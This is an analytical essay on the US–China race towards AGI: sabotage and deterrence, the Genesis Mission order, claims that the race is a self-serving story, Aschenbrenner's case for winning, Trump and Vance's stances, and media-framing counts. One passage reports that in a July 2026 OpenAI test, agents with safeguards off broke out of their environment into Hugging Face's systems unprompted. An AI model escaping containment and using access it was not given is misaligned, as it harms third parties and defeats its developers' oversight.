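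The risk of domestic upheaval is a weaker deterrent to racing. The officials and executives who decide whether to race are among the people most likely to control the resulting system, so the danger to democracy may not deter them. China's rulers have no liberal democracy to lose, although they would worry about a rival faction gaining control of the system.

Governments may also want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States has no reason to race if rivals are unaware of superintelligence, but a state that wanted dominance would see that as the ideal time to get ahead. The first Manhattan Project is a discouraging example, because the United States began it for fear of a German bomb but continued after Allied investigators found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of that finding.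 If governments value victory much more than joint restraint, the two countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it trusted the other not to.

### Could a project stay secret?

Hiding the existence of such a project looks nearly impossible, but hiding its purpose may be much easier. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was doubtful in 2024 and is harder to believe now, because companies build the most capable models in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. A satellite image could show the building but not what its chips were computing. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

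If a Manhattan Project for AGI were hard to detect, rivals might not notice it in time to attack. The proposed remedy would also be weaker, since inspectors checking an agreement would rely on many of the same signs as spies. But a project that stayed secret would escape public scrutiny as well as Chinese intelligence, which would make the danger to democracy worse. Secrecy would therefore answer the objection about sabotage without making the project much more attractive.

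### Would anyone carry out the sabotage?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves have doubts about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the deterrence proposal in their 2025 essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

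History offers some support for these doubts. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union used spies and built its own bomb rather than attack American bomb factories. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence might well do the same.

Covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing but less useful as a deterrent, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. A secret attack on a training run can only cause delay, and the attacker may have to repeat it because the victim can restart from a saved copy. Fear of sabotage may also lead companies to hide their work or spread it over many sites, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

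But deterrence does not require certainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a rival might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. The United States and China could already end up fighting over Taiwan. The threat of sabotage is probably too weak to keep the peace reliably, as MAIM requires, but strong enough to make a bid for monopoly dangerous.

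### What happened next

Congress has not set up the programme that the commission proposed. The nearest equivalent is the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which Trump signed on 24 November 2025. In it, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and declared that America was in a race for global technology dominance in AI.

The programme is narrower than the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. Trump told the Department of Energy, which grew partly out of that project, to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. He gave the department 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical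 materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

The order does not mention AGI. It contains neither the multiyear contracts nor the DX rating that the commission wanted. It also provides no money, which only Congress can appropriate, so the department must work within whatever funds it is given. That December, the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but these did not pay the companies to build AGI.

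The content of the Genesis Mission is closer to the "tool AI" that Tegmark recommends than to the project he attacked. It is still connected to the race, because better chips and automated research could both speed up AI development. By comparing this science platform to the Manhattan Project, a secret weapons programme, the White House may also alarm China without gaining any military advantage. That matters because a rival's decision to race or sabotage depends on what it thinks Washington is doing.

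The commission's own concerns have also shifted. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by its research staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but mainly warns about Chinese companies using open AI models in factories across the country. The companies are collecting data that will improve the next models, and American controls on advanced chips may not stop them. This is a contest over who uses AI best, which no one can win by building a particular machine first.

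American companies are racing without the programme that the commission requested, and the objections to a government project also apply to them. China would have as much reason to fear a superintelligence built by a company as one built by the Department of Energy, and the American government would have less control over how quickly the company built it.

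## The claim that the race is a self-serving story

Most of the warnings described so far treat the race between the United States and China as a fact. Some scholars doubt that China is racing towards AGI. They think that American companies and officials promote the idea partly because it is useful to them, and that repeating it could bring about a real race.

### When talk of a race is a risk in itself

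In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as the dangers of an actual race. They wrote the paper in late 2017, a few months after China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and governments were setting ambitious goals. But they warned that race rhetoric could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

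A description can have these effects if people act on what they expect their rivals to do. In the earlier trust dilemma, with a 40% chance that racing causes a catastrophe, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will too. Suppose a government starts out 80% confident, and a year of speeches about the rival's ambitions lowers this to 60%. It will begin to race even though the rival has done nothing new. Once the rival notices, it will have a good reason to race too.

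The race story could not be self-fulfilling in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country's best choice is the same whatever it expects its rival to do. So people who call the story self-fulfilling are assuming that the two countries could still trust each other enough to hold back.

One can also accept the warning and still think the race is real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that a race, real or imagined, makes precautions less likely, but adds that in practice a race had begun long before.

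### What Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which addresses the strong version of the race, in which China and the United States compete to turn superintelligence into lasting dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he finds it plausible that a leader in AI could one day do this. But he disputes that China is racing to do it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

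Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the same point for general readers in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. So "fiction" is a narrower claim than it seems. The two countries plainly compete over chips, exports and military technology, and he can accept this while denying that Beijing is trying to build a machine that would let it rule the world.

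### How the story took hold in Washington

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines who spread the story and discusses technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. One co-author, a journalist, told much of the same history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. A defence contractor and a think tank soon compared the AI contest with the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

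In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

The story then moved into official policy. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and senior officials grew more worried about AGI. They came to believe that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would keep the advantage. If they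 were right, the United States had to stop China from building it first, and controlling chips was the obvious way.

President Trump continued the race but changed what counted as winning. Several of his officials did not expect AGI soon, and one adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. For David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. That gave the United States a reason to sell chips abroad, whereas Biden's officials had wanted to withhold them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was racing China to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this.

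Companies have used the race to ask for very different things. Transformer gives these examples:

| Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Scale AI and Palantir | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Fewer controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI, in its 2025 advice to the White House | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
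| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | No compulsory safety tests for powerful models in California |
| A group funded by Meta | No patchwork of state laws on AI |

OpenAI's document mentions China more than thirty times and brings it into every proposal. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

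The table is good evidence that the story is useful, but it does not show that the story is false, because a company can make money from a true warning. "Self-serving" fits some promoters better than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund soon after writing that the free world's survival was at stake, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may still have believed what he wrote. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters probably believe the story while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, as interested groups have done before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

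The Biden administration's version also owed a lot to people whose main concern was catastrophe. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whom WIRED connected with the export controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Transformer thinks shaped the administration's views. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. So part of the race story came from people in AI safety, which makes it harder to explain as a lobbying campaign by companies that wanted to avoid rules.

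### The race as a reason not to regulate

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, examines the story's effect on law. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself safer by giving up safety rules to stay ahead.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that America might otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that companies and security officials have also cited the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules.

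Abiri argues that the same reasoning weakens rules abroad. The Trump administration threatened to withdraw from international agreements on AI and pressed allies to deregulate, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri says governments that fear falling behind will sign declarations of principle but few binding agreements.

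Abiri does not ask whether the arms race is real. He supposes that it is, and asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. He thinks it would have to meet three conditions:

1. A lead must last. But the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
2. Rules must slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
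3. Speed must make the country safer overall. He expects it to give adversaries better tools for propaganda, spread knowledge of biological weapons and eventually lead to AGI that nobody can control.

The shrinking gap is good evidence that a lead in ordinary models does not last, though someone like David Sacks could use the same figures to show that China is close behind. The figures also don't show what would happen in an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months might grow. The car example is weaker because environmental standards gave buyers and manufacturers a reason to switch to a different product, while a compulsory safety test mostly delays the same one.

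Still, Abiri's argument can persuade people whom Ó hÉigeartaigh's cannot. A senator who is certain that China is racing will dismiss the claim that it isn't, but may care that abandoning safety rules would yield a lead of only a few months.

### What China is aiming for

The Chinese government, as well as the American one, has treated AI as a field of international competition. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the State Council's 2017 plan called on China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in that competition. China was to become the main leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. But countries have also sought to lead in steel and solar panels without expecting one product to decide the leader permanently.

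More recent plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI. Its purpose is to spread AI through the country's industries, strengthen the economy and help with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that the country will "explore" paths for developing it. China's main economic planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a goal to reach first.

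The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need to do. This is better evidence than the wording of the plans, because a government can leave a secret ambition out of a published document but would find it harder to hide a reorganisation of its data centres.

Specialists in both countries give similar accounts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that spreading AI through existing industries suits a country with plenty of factories and industrial data but fewer advanced chips. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that enlarging language models will lead to AGI.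 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks that true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more concerned with what the race story does to relations between the two countries. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the story makes speed the priority, turns sharing information into a political risk, and leads officials to see precautions as hostile moves. Xiao adds a danger specific to AI, which is that a malfunctioning system may look like a deliberate attack, and governments that already distrust each other may have little time to find out which it was. The essay contains no evidence about whether Beijing wants AGI, though, and a scholar at a leading Chinese university might be reluctant to publish any.

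The strongest evidence against this claim is that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cites the Alibaba chief executive's statement that AGI is now the company's primary objective. Transformer replies that the Chinese companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

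That comparison is better evidence of Chinese companies' means than of their intentions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, while Chinese developers turned to models that need less computing power. Ng told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. These constraints explain why Chinese companies are not racing in the American way, but leave open whether they would if they had the chips.

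Some American politicians think China's demand for chips shows that it is racing to build AGI. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes a hearing at which John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case and asked why China was so desperate for American chips. His own answer was that AI was changing war, government and business. That is a good reason to want chips, but it would apply even if China had no interest in AGI.

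By spring 2026, there was fairly good evidence that the Chinese government had not organised a national drive for AGI, much weaker evidence that it did not want AGI, and clear evidence that some Chinese companies wanted it. An American official who opposes slowing down could accept all of this and still worry that a Chinese company would reach AGI first if American companies stopped, since a company a few months behind could do that without a national plan. But the lack of a national plan also means that Beijing could restrain its companies without abandoning a national goal, if it came to see them as dangerous.

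### The quarrel with the "suicide race" camp

Tegmark and Ó hÉigeartaigh both think that American companies are really pursuing AGI and that an American race for superintelligence would draw China in. Tegmark said in Lisbon that the Chinese government had no incentive to race. The two disagree about what to say in public. Tegmark warns of a race that must stop, while Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that telling people China is already racing helps draw it into the race.

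A campaigner could tell a senator that the race with China will end in disaster for both countries, or that American companies are racing one another while the Chinese government has not yet joined in. The first version raises the question of what happens if China refuses to stop. The second makes domestic regulation look much safer and Tegmark's plan more believable, since he expects each country to regulate its companies out of self-interest.

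Ó hÉigeartaigh's version also carries a risk. If Beijing announced a national AGI programme next year, the argument for regulation on the grounds that China is not racing would fail, whereas Tegmark's would still hold. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, already describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and the other between the superpowers.

### Do the warnings feed the race?

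People who warn that superintelligence could end humanity have to say that it would be enormously powerful, and they usually add that it may come soon. People who want to win the race believe both things too. A listener who accepts both claims and trusts American engineers to keep control has heard an argument for racing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

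The Biden administration's policy on China is the best historical evidence for the complaint. People who worried about catastrophic risk helped bring the idea of a sudden, decisive AGI into government, where officials treated it as a reason to hold China back. But some officials would have wanted to restrict China's access to chips anyway. And the idea officials adopted was that the first to build AGI would dominate, which Tegmark denies. The episode is stronger evidence against stressing how powerful AGI would be than against warning that its builder would lose control of it.

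There is also some evidence, though only a single remark, that official American race talk weakens caution in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its action plan, which opens with the claim that America is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

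Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures and the United States then takes more aggressive steps. Beijing may be reacting mainly to the controls, in which case changing how Washington talks about AI would not help much.

People who oppose the race can still be seen as taking a side in it. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives criticised him for appearing with them, and the head of the group funded by Meta said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, although the US and Chinese governments were reportedly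 considering official talks on AI at the time.

Critics also find it hard to avoid the language they object to. When officials ask who is winning, Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar answer that AI is winning. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, end their paper by warning that AI could win the race. The line is memorable because it names an unexpected winner, but it still describes a race, so someone who remembers only half of it may come away thinking there is one.

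## The case for racing and for leading carefully

Many people want the United States to reach AGI first partly because they think AGI could be catastrophic. Others who want the United States to win think warnings about losing control are exaggerated or self-interested. The Trump administration has drawn on both positions.

### Aschenbrenner: the free world must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for winning the AI race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays he published in June 2024. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that he expected AGI as soon as 2027.

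In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with no clear advantage in numbers destroyed that army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. He thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead did.

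He expects this advantage to defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A dictator who won could also make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt.

The Gulf War is an imperfect precedent. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead came from weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained. Superintelligent designers would still need factories and time for testing, and Aschenbrenner admits that such constraints could slow things down.

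Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was behind but could catch up by building faster and stealing algorithms. His reasons were that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that security at American laboratories was so poor that theft would be trivial. He was forecasting what Beijing would do once it grasped the importance of AGI, so evidence that China has no national drive for AGI today does not refute him. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a forecast makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because the narrative of defending the nation prevailed over the narrative of protecting everyone.

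Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a few hundred would have been overwhelming. He thinks an AI treaty would be like complete disarmament, because a few months' lead could be decisive. On this reasoning, a treaty can hold only if governments can detect cheating and respond before the cheater reaches superintelligence.

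That argument assumes that a government could gain by breaking the treaty. If both governments thought that whoever broke it would lose control of the resulting AI, neither would be tempted. Aschenbrenner does not think a government that broke the treaty would lose control. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of the series, he writes that people are summoning an "alien species" that they cannot yet fully control, but he calls the risks "manageable". He rejects both the "doomers", who want an indefinite pause, and the "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who deny the danger and want to go faster.

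Aschenbrenner would accept that the race is the catastrophe only if he stopped believing that a country with a good lead can manage the risks. Critics of racing can also cite his own warning that a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that victory in such a race would probably be pyrrhic. American and Chinese models have drawn closer since he wrote, so the race he recommended may be becoming the kind of close race he warned about.

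### The administration's answer

Trump reaches the same conclusion as Aschenbrenner but does not share his fears. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not explain how. He said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", and accused unnamed "negative forces" of raising dangers that he said would not happen.

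The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China (*Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also called himself the "Hoax Buster" and asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

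Many people could accept this argument without the insults. It holds that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as Trump put it in a post quoted in Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), so it can stop them if they do something dangerous, and new rules would mostly slow down Americans. The claim about existing power has some support, since the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But a government that can ban one company's model can probably slow the others too, so it has less excuse for treating the race between American companies as beyond its control.

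Vice President JD Vance made a more careful case. He told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to be begging for regulation, and that the request might be a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) adds that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks and kept the United States ahead of China. In an interview relayed by Arvinte's *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (2026), he said he was more worried about rules that protected the companies from antitrust law or let them behave like a cartel. He also said that he had seen no evidence that AGI would destroy human life, and that the gradual loss of privacy concerned him much more than killer robots.

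The antitrust worry is reasonable, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and such an agreement could help the current leaders stay ahead. But Vance also told the companies on the All-In podcast, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", as reported in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He advises each company to stop but distrusts both agreements between them and the rules they ask for, which leaves them in the prisoner's dilemma that an outside penalty could end.

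He also advised giving businesses tools to defend themselves against AI that can hack. Those tools would help against cyberattacks, but not against a system that escapes its developers.

According to Salon, Vance differs from Trump only in tone. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, treats Vance's willingness to consider a real risk as a break with Trump, who calls AI takeover a hoax. The difference had not changed American policy by 19 November, when Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI. He also said that "we have to be careful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, which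 would rule out many more rules. Days earlier, his administration had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres in five other countries.

For the US to slow down, two beliefs would have to change in Washington. Trump would have to take loss of control seriously, and others, who already half accept the danger, would have to become less worried that China would carry on regardless. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also feared losing the American edge. Evidence of danger would not persuade him to slow down unless he also had a reason to expect China to do the same.

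Critics of the race reply that winning cannot protect a country from its own AI system. A 2026 opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams argues that a government responsible for protecting its citizens would have to halt the development of superintelligence at once. This argument is persuasive only to people who already think the danger is serious, and Trump does not think it is.

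### Leading in order to be safe

A more cautious argument for racing is that the front-runner can make everyone safer. Dario Amodei's 2024 plan for an "entente" of democracies relies on this idea, and Aschenbrenner points to nuclear policy as the precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they joined a system to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it had the military power to back up the offer.

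A lead also gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, or devote a large share of its computing power to safety research. Stopping for six months would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. If falling behind is unacceptable, only the country with the larger lead could stop for that long.

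The arithmetic assumes that one party holds the lead and can decide how to use it. In practice, an American company may be two years ahead of its Chinese rivals but only weeks ahead of another American company, so it would lose its domestic lead if it stopped. The country can use its lead to improve safety only if the government slows all the companies at once or combines their work into a single project.

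Using the lead for safety means letting it shrink, so the government must also be willing to do that, whereas Trump wants to keep the lead. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, makes a related objection that Amodei's plan gives this power to "the world's most lethal military machine" under a president it considers dangerous. The objection is about one president, but any plan to lead carefully depends on who is in charge when it is time to slow down.

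The front-runner would then have to bargain. Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept limits on dangerous technology. But if the United States could disarm China, it could also break its promises, and Beijing would have to accept the offer just as it was losing the means to enforce it. China would also be most tempted to attack American data centres at that point.

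A better argument for having a careful company at the frontier is that it might find proof of danger before anyone else does. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post about an essay that Amodei published in January 2026, asked whether Amodei might still find evidence that would make China stop. The commenter cited *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which successive systems go from mostly obedient to hostile. In that story, the earlier systems were not yet seriously misaligned, so nobody could have found proof that they were. A careful company might therefore have to build a dangerous system before it could prove the danger.

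People who want to lead carefully would have to give up the belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. If the race could be stopped, having a safer front-runner would matter much less.

### Tegmark's two camps

After his institute organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, Tegmark wrote that this belief had split the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Its members say that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, Moloch, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B does not want to race because it expects racing to lead to a system that nobody can control, tyranny or human extinction.

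He argues that earlier statements hid this division. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that treated the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. That does not prove that they all want to race, since someone could refuse because a ban seems unenforceable or because signing would be bad for business. Tegmark also mentions a person at a leading company who agreed with the statement but feared for his career.

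Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. This distinction had become less accurate by September 2026, when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down while governments introduced American and global rules. He was still building more capable systems, though, and waiting to see what his rivals would do. Support for regulation therefore no longer shows which camp someone belongs to, but refusing to build superintelligence until there is a way to control it still does.

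### The sceptics

Some people reject both camps because they doubt the danger is real. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Ball is claiming both that the danger is unreal and that the warnings are useful to those who make them.

The sceptics' best evidence for the first claim is how vague the warnings can be. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, put the risk that AI would destroy humanity by 2030 at more than 10%. Within about a week, according to Digi24, he admitted that it was very difficult to convey specific scenarios in which this would happen. Hinton told the BBC that month that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk reliably. A warning can be sound without a detailed scenario, just as a beginner can be sure of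 losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. But the comparison assumes that the machine will be much cleverer than people and will be working against them, which the sceptics doubt.

Others distrust strict rules as a remedy. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), a conservative opinion article, argues that the largest companies could afford to comply and their smaller competitors could not. The rules would be hardest on open-source AI, which outsiders can download and change, because no gatekeeper controls what happens to it afterwards. This is a real drawback, but the lack of a gatekeeper is also why people concerned about dangerous models worry about open release, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

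Self-interest explains less than these critics suggest. Slower development would cost the industry money, and technology-related shares fell on 14 September when investors considered the possibility of a slowdown. Vance himself said that people who knew Amodei thought he was sincere, and that Amodei's request was not about capturing the regulators.

Recent incidents are a better test of the sceptics' view. Common Dreams reports that in July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test with some of its usual safeguards switched off. About 1,200 AI agents set up an improvised message board, and some broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. A sceptic can say that a company carelessly tested a hacking tool and then contained it. But OpenAI did not want its agents to break into another company's network, and more capable systems will probably be harder to contain.

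Sceptics would have to be convinced that failures like this get worse as systems improve, faster than people get better at preventing them. Those who see the race as the danger could also ask sceptics to accept a weaker claim. The German computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius, whom Common Dreams cites, thinks the gravest risks come before superintelligence, when people let existing systems make irreversible decisions, such as an order to fire. Someone who thinks extinction is science fiction could still oppose a race to hand such decisions to AI.

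### Where the disagreement lies

- How likely is loss of control, and would going slower help? Coxon thinks slowing down could reduce the risk to zero, whereas MIRI expects today's methods to fail at any speed.
- What would China do if America slowed down? What it is doing now is only partial evidence, because Aschenbrenner expects it to start racing later and Tegmark expects it to regulate its companies for its own sake.
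- Does a lead buy safety? It does only if it is longer than the safety work takes, and if whoever holds it is willing to lose some of it.
- Can governments check an agreement? They would have to discover cheating and act on it before the cheat could finish. If a secret project needed years, occasional inspections might be enough, but if it needed only weeks, even constant monitoring might be too slow.

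## How far the framings reached mainstream news

Most people hear about the AI race from journalists. A journalist can ignore the idea that the race itself is the danger, quote someone who believes it, or explain it as part of the story. Researchers have counted a great deal of AI coverage since 2012, but hardly any of their counts separate writers who want to win the race from those who want to stop it.

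### Counting talk of competition

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, has the largest count of race language. The researchers searched more than seven million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 3,207 of those, or 2.6%, used any of the four frames they looked for.

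| Frame | What it describes | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between companies or countries | 1,702 |
| World without work | AI replacing workers | 688 |
| Economic gold rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 |

Competition was easily the most common of the four framings, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. But it appeared in only about 1.4% of AI articles. Most of the other articles reported company results, advertised products or mentioned AI in passing.

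Imbrie and colleagues searched by computer for "AI" within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry", "Sputnik" or "strategic advantage". Twenty characters is about three words, so the search could miss a writer who described the race over several sentences. None of their listed terms would catch "suicide race". To check for misses, they read 250 articles and found six that probably should have counted. They present this as reassuring, but six in 250 is 2.4%, almost the same share as the search had found. If that rate held for all the AI articles without a frame, the search missed about 2,900 of them. The true total could be nearly double the published one, though six articles is a small number to extrapolate from.

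Many of the articles were press releases. PR Newswire, which distributes them, supplied 28% of the AI articles. Its releases used the competition frame 380 times, compared with 105 times in The New York Times and 119 times at CNN. PR Newswire and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for about 30% of all uses of the frame. The database did not include The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal.

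The count also mixes opposite opinions of the race. Imbrie and colleagues illustrate the competition frame with a CBS News article, which reported that tensions between the United States and China were "stoking the narrative of an all-out artificial intelligence arms race". A reporter who calls the arms race a narrative keeps some distance from it, but the article is counted the same way as a speech demanding victory. CSET's earlier and much smaller study sorted uses of the frame by the writer's purpose, which is closer to what is needed here. CSET dropped that sorting in the larger search so that it could cover more text.

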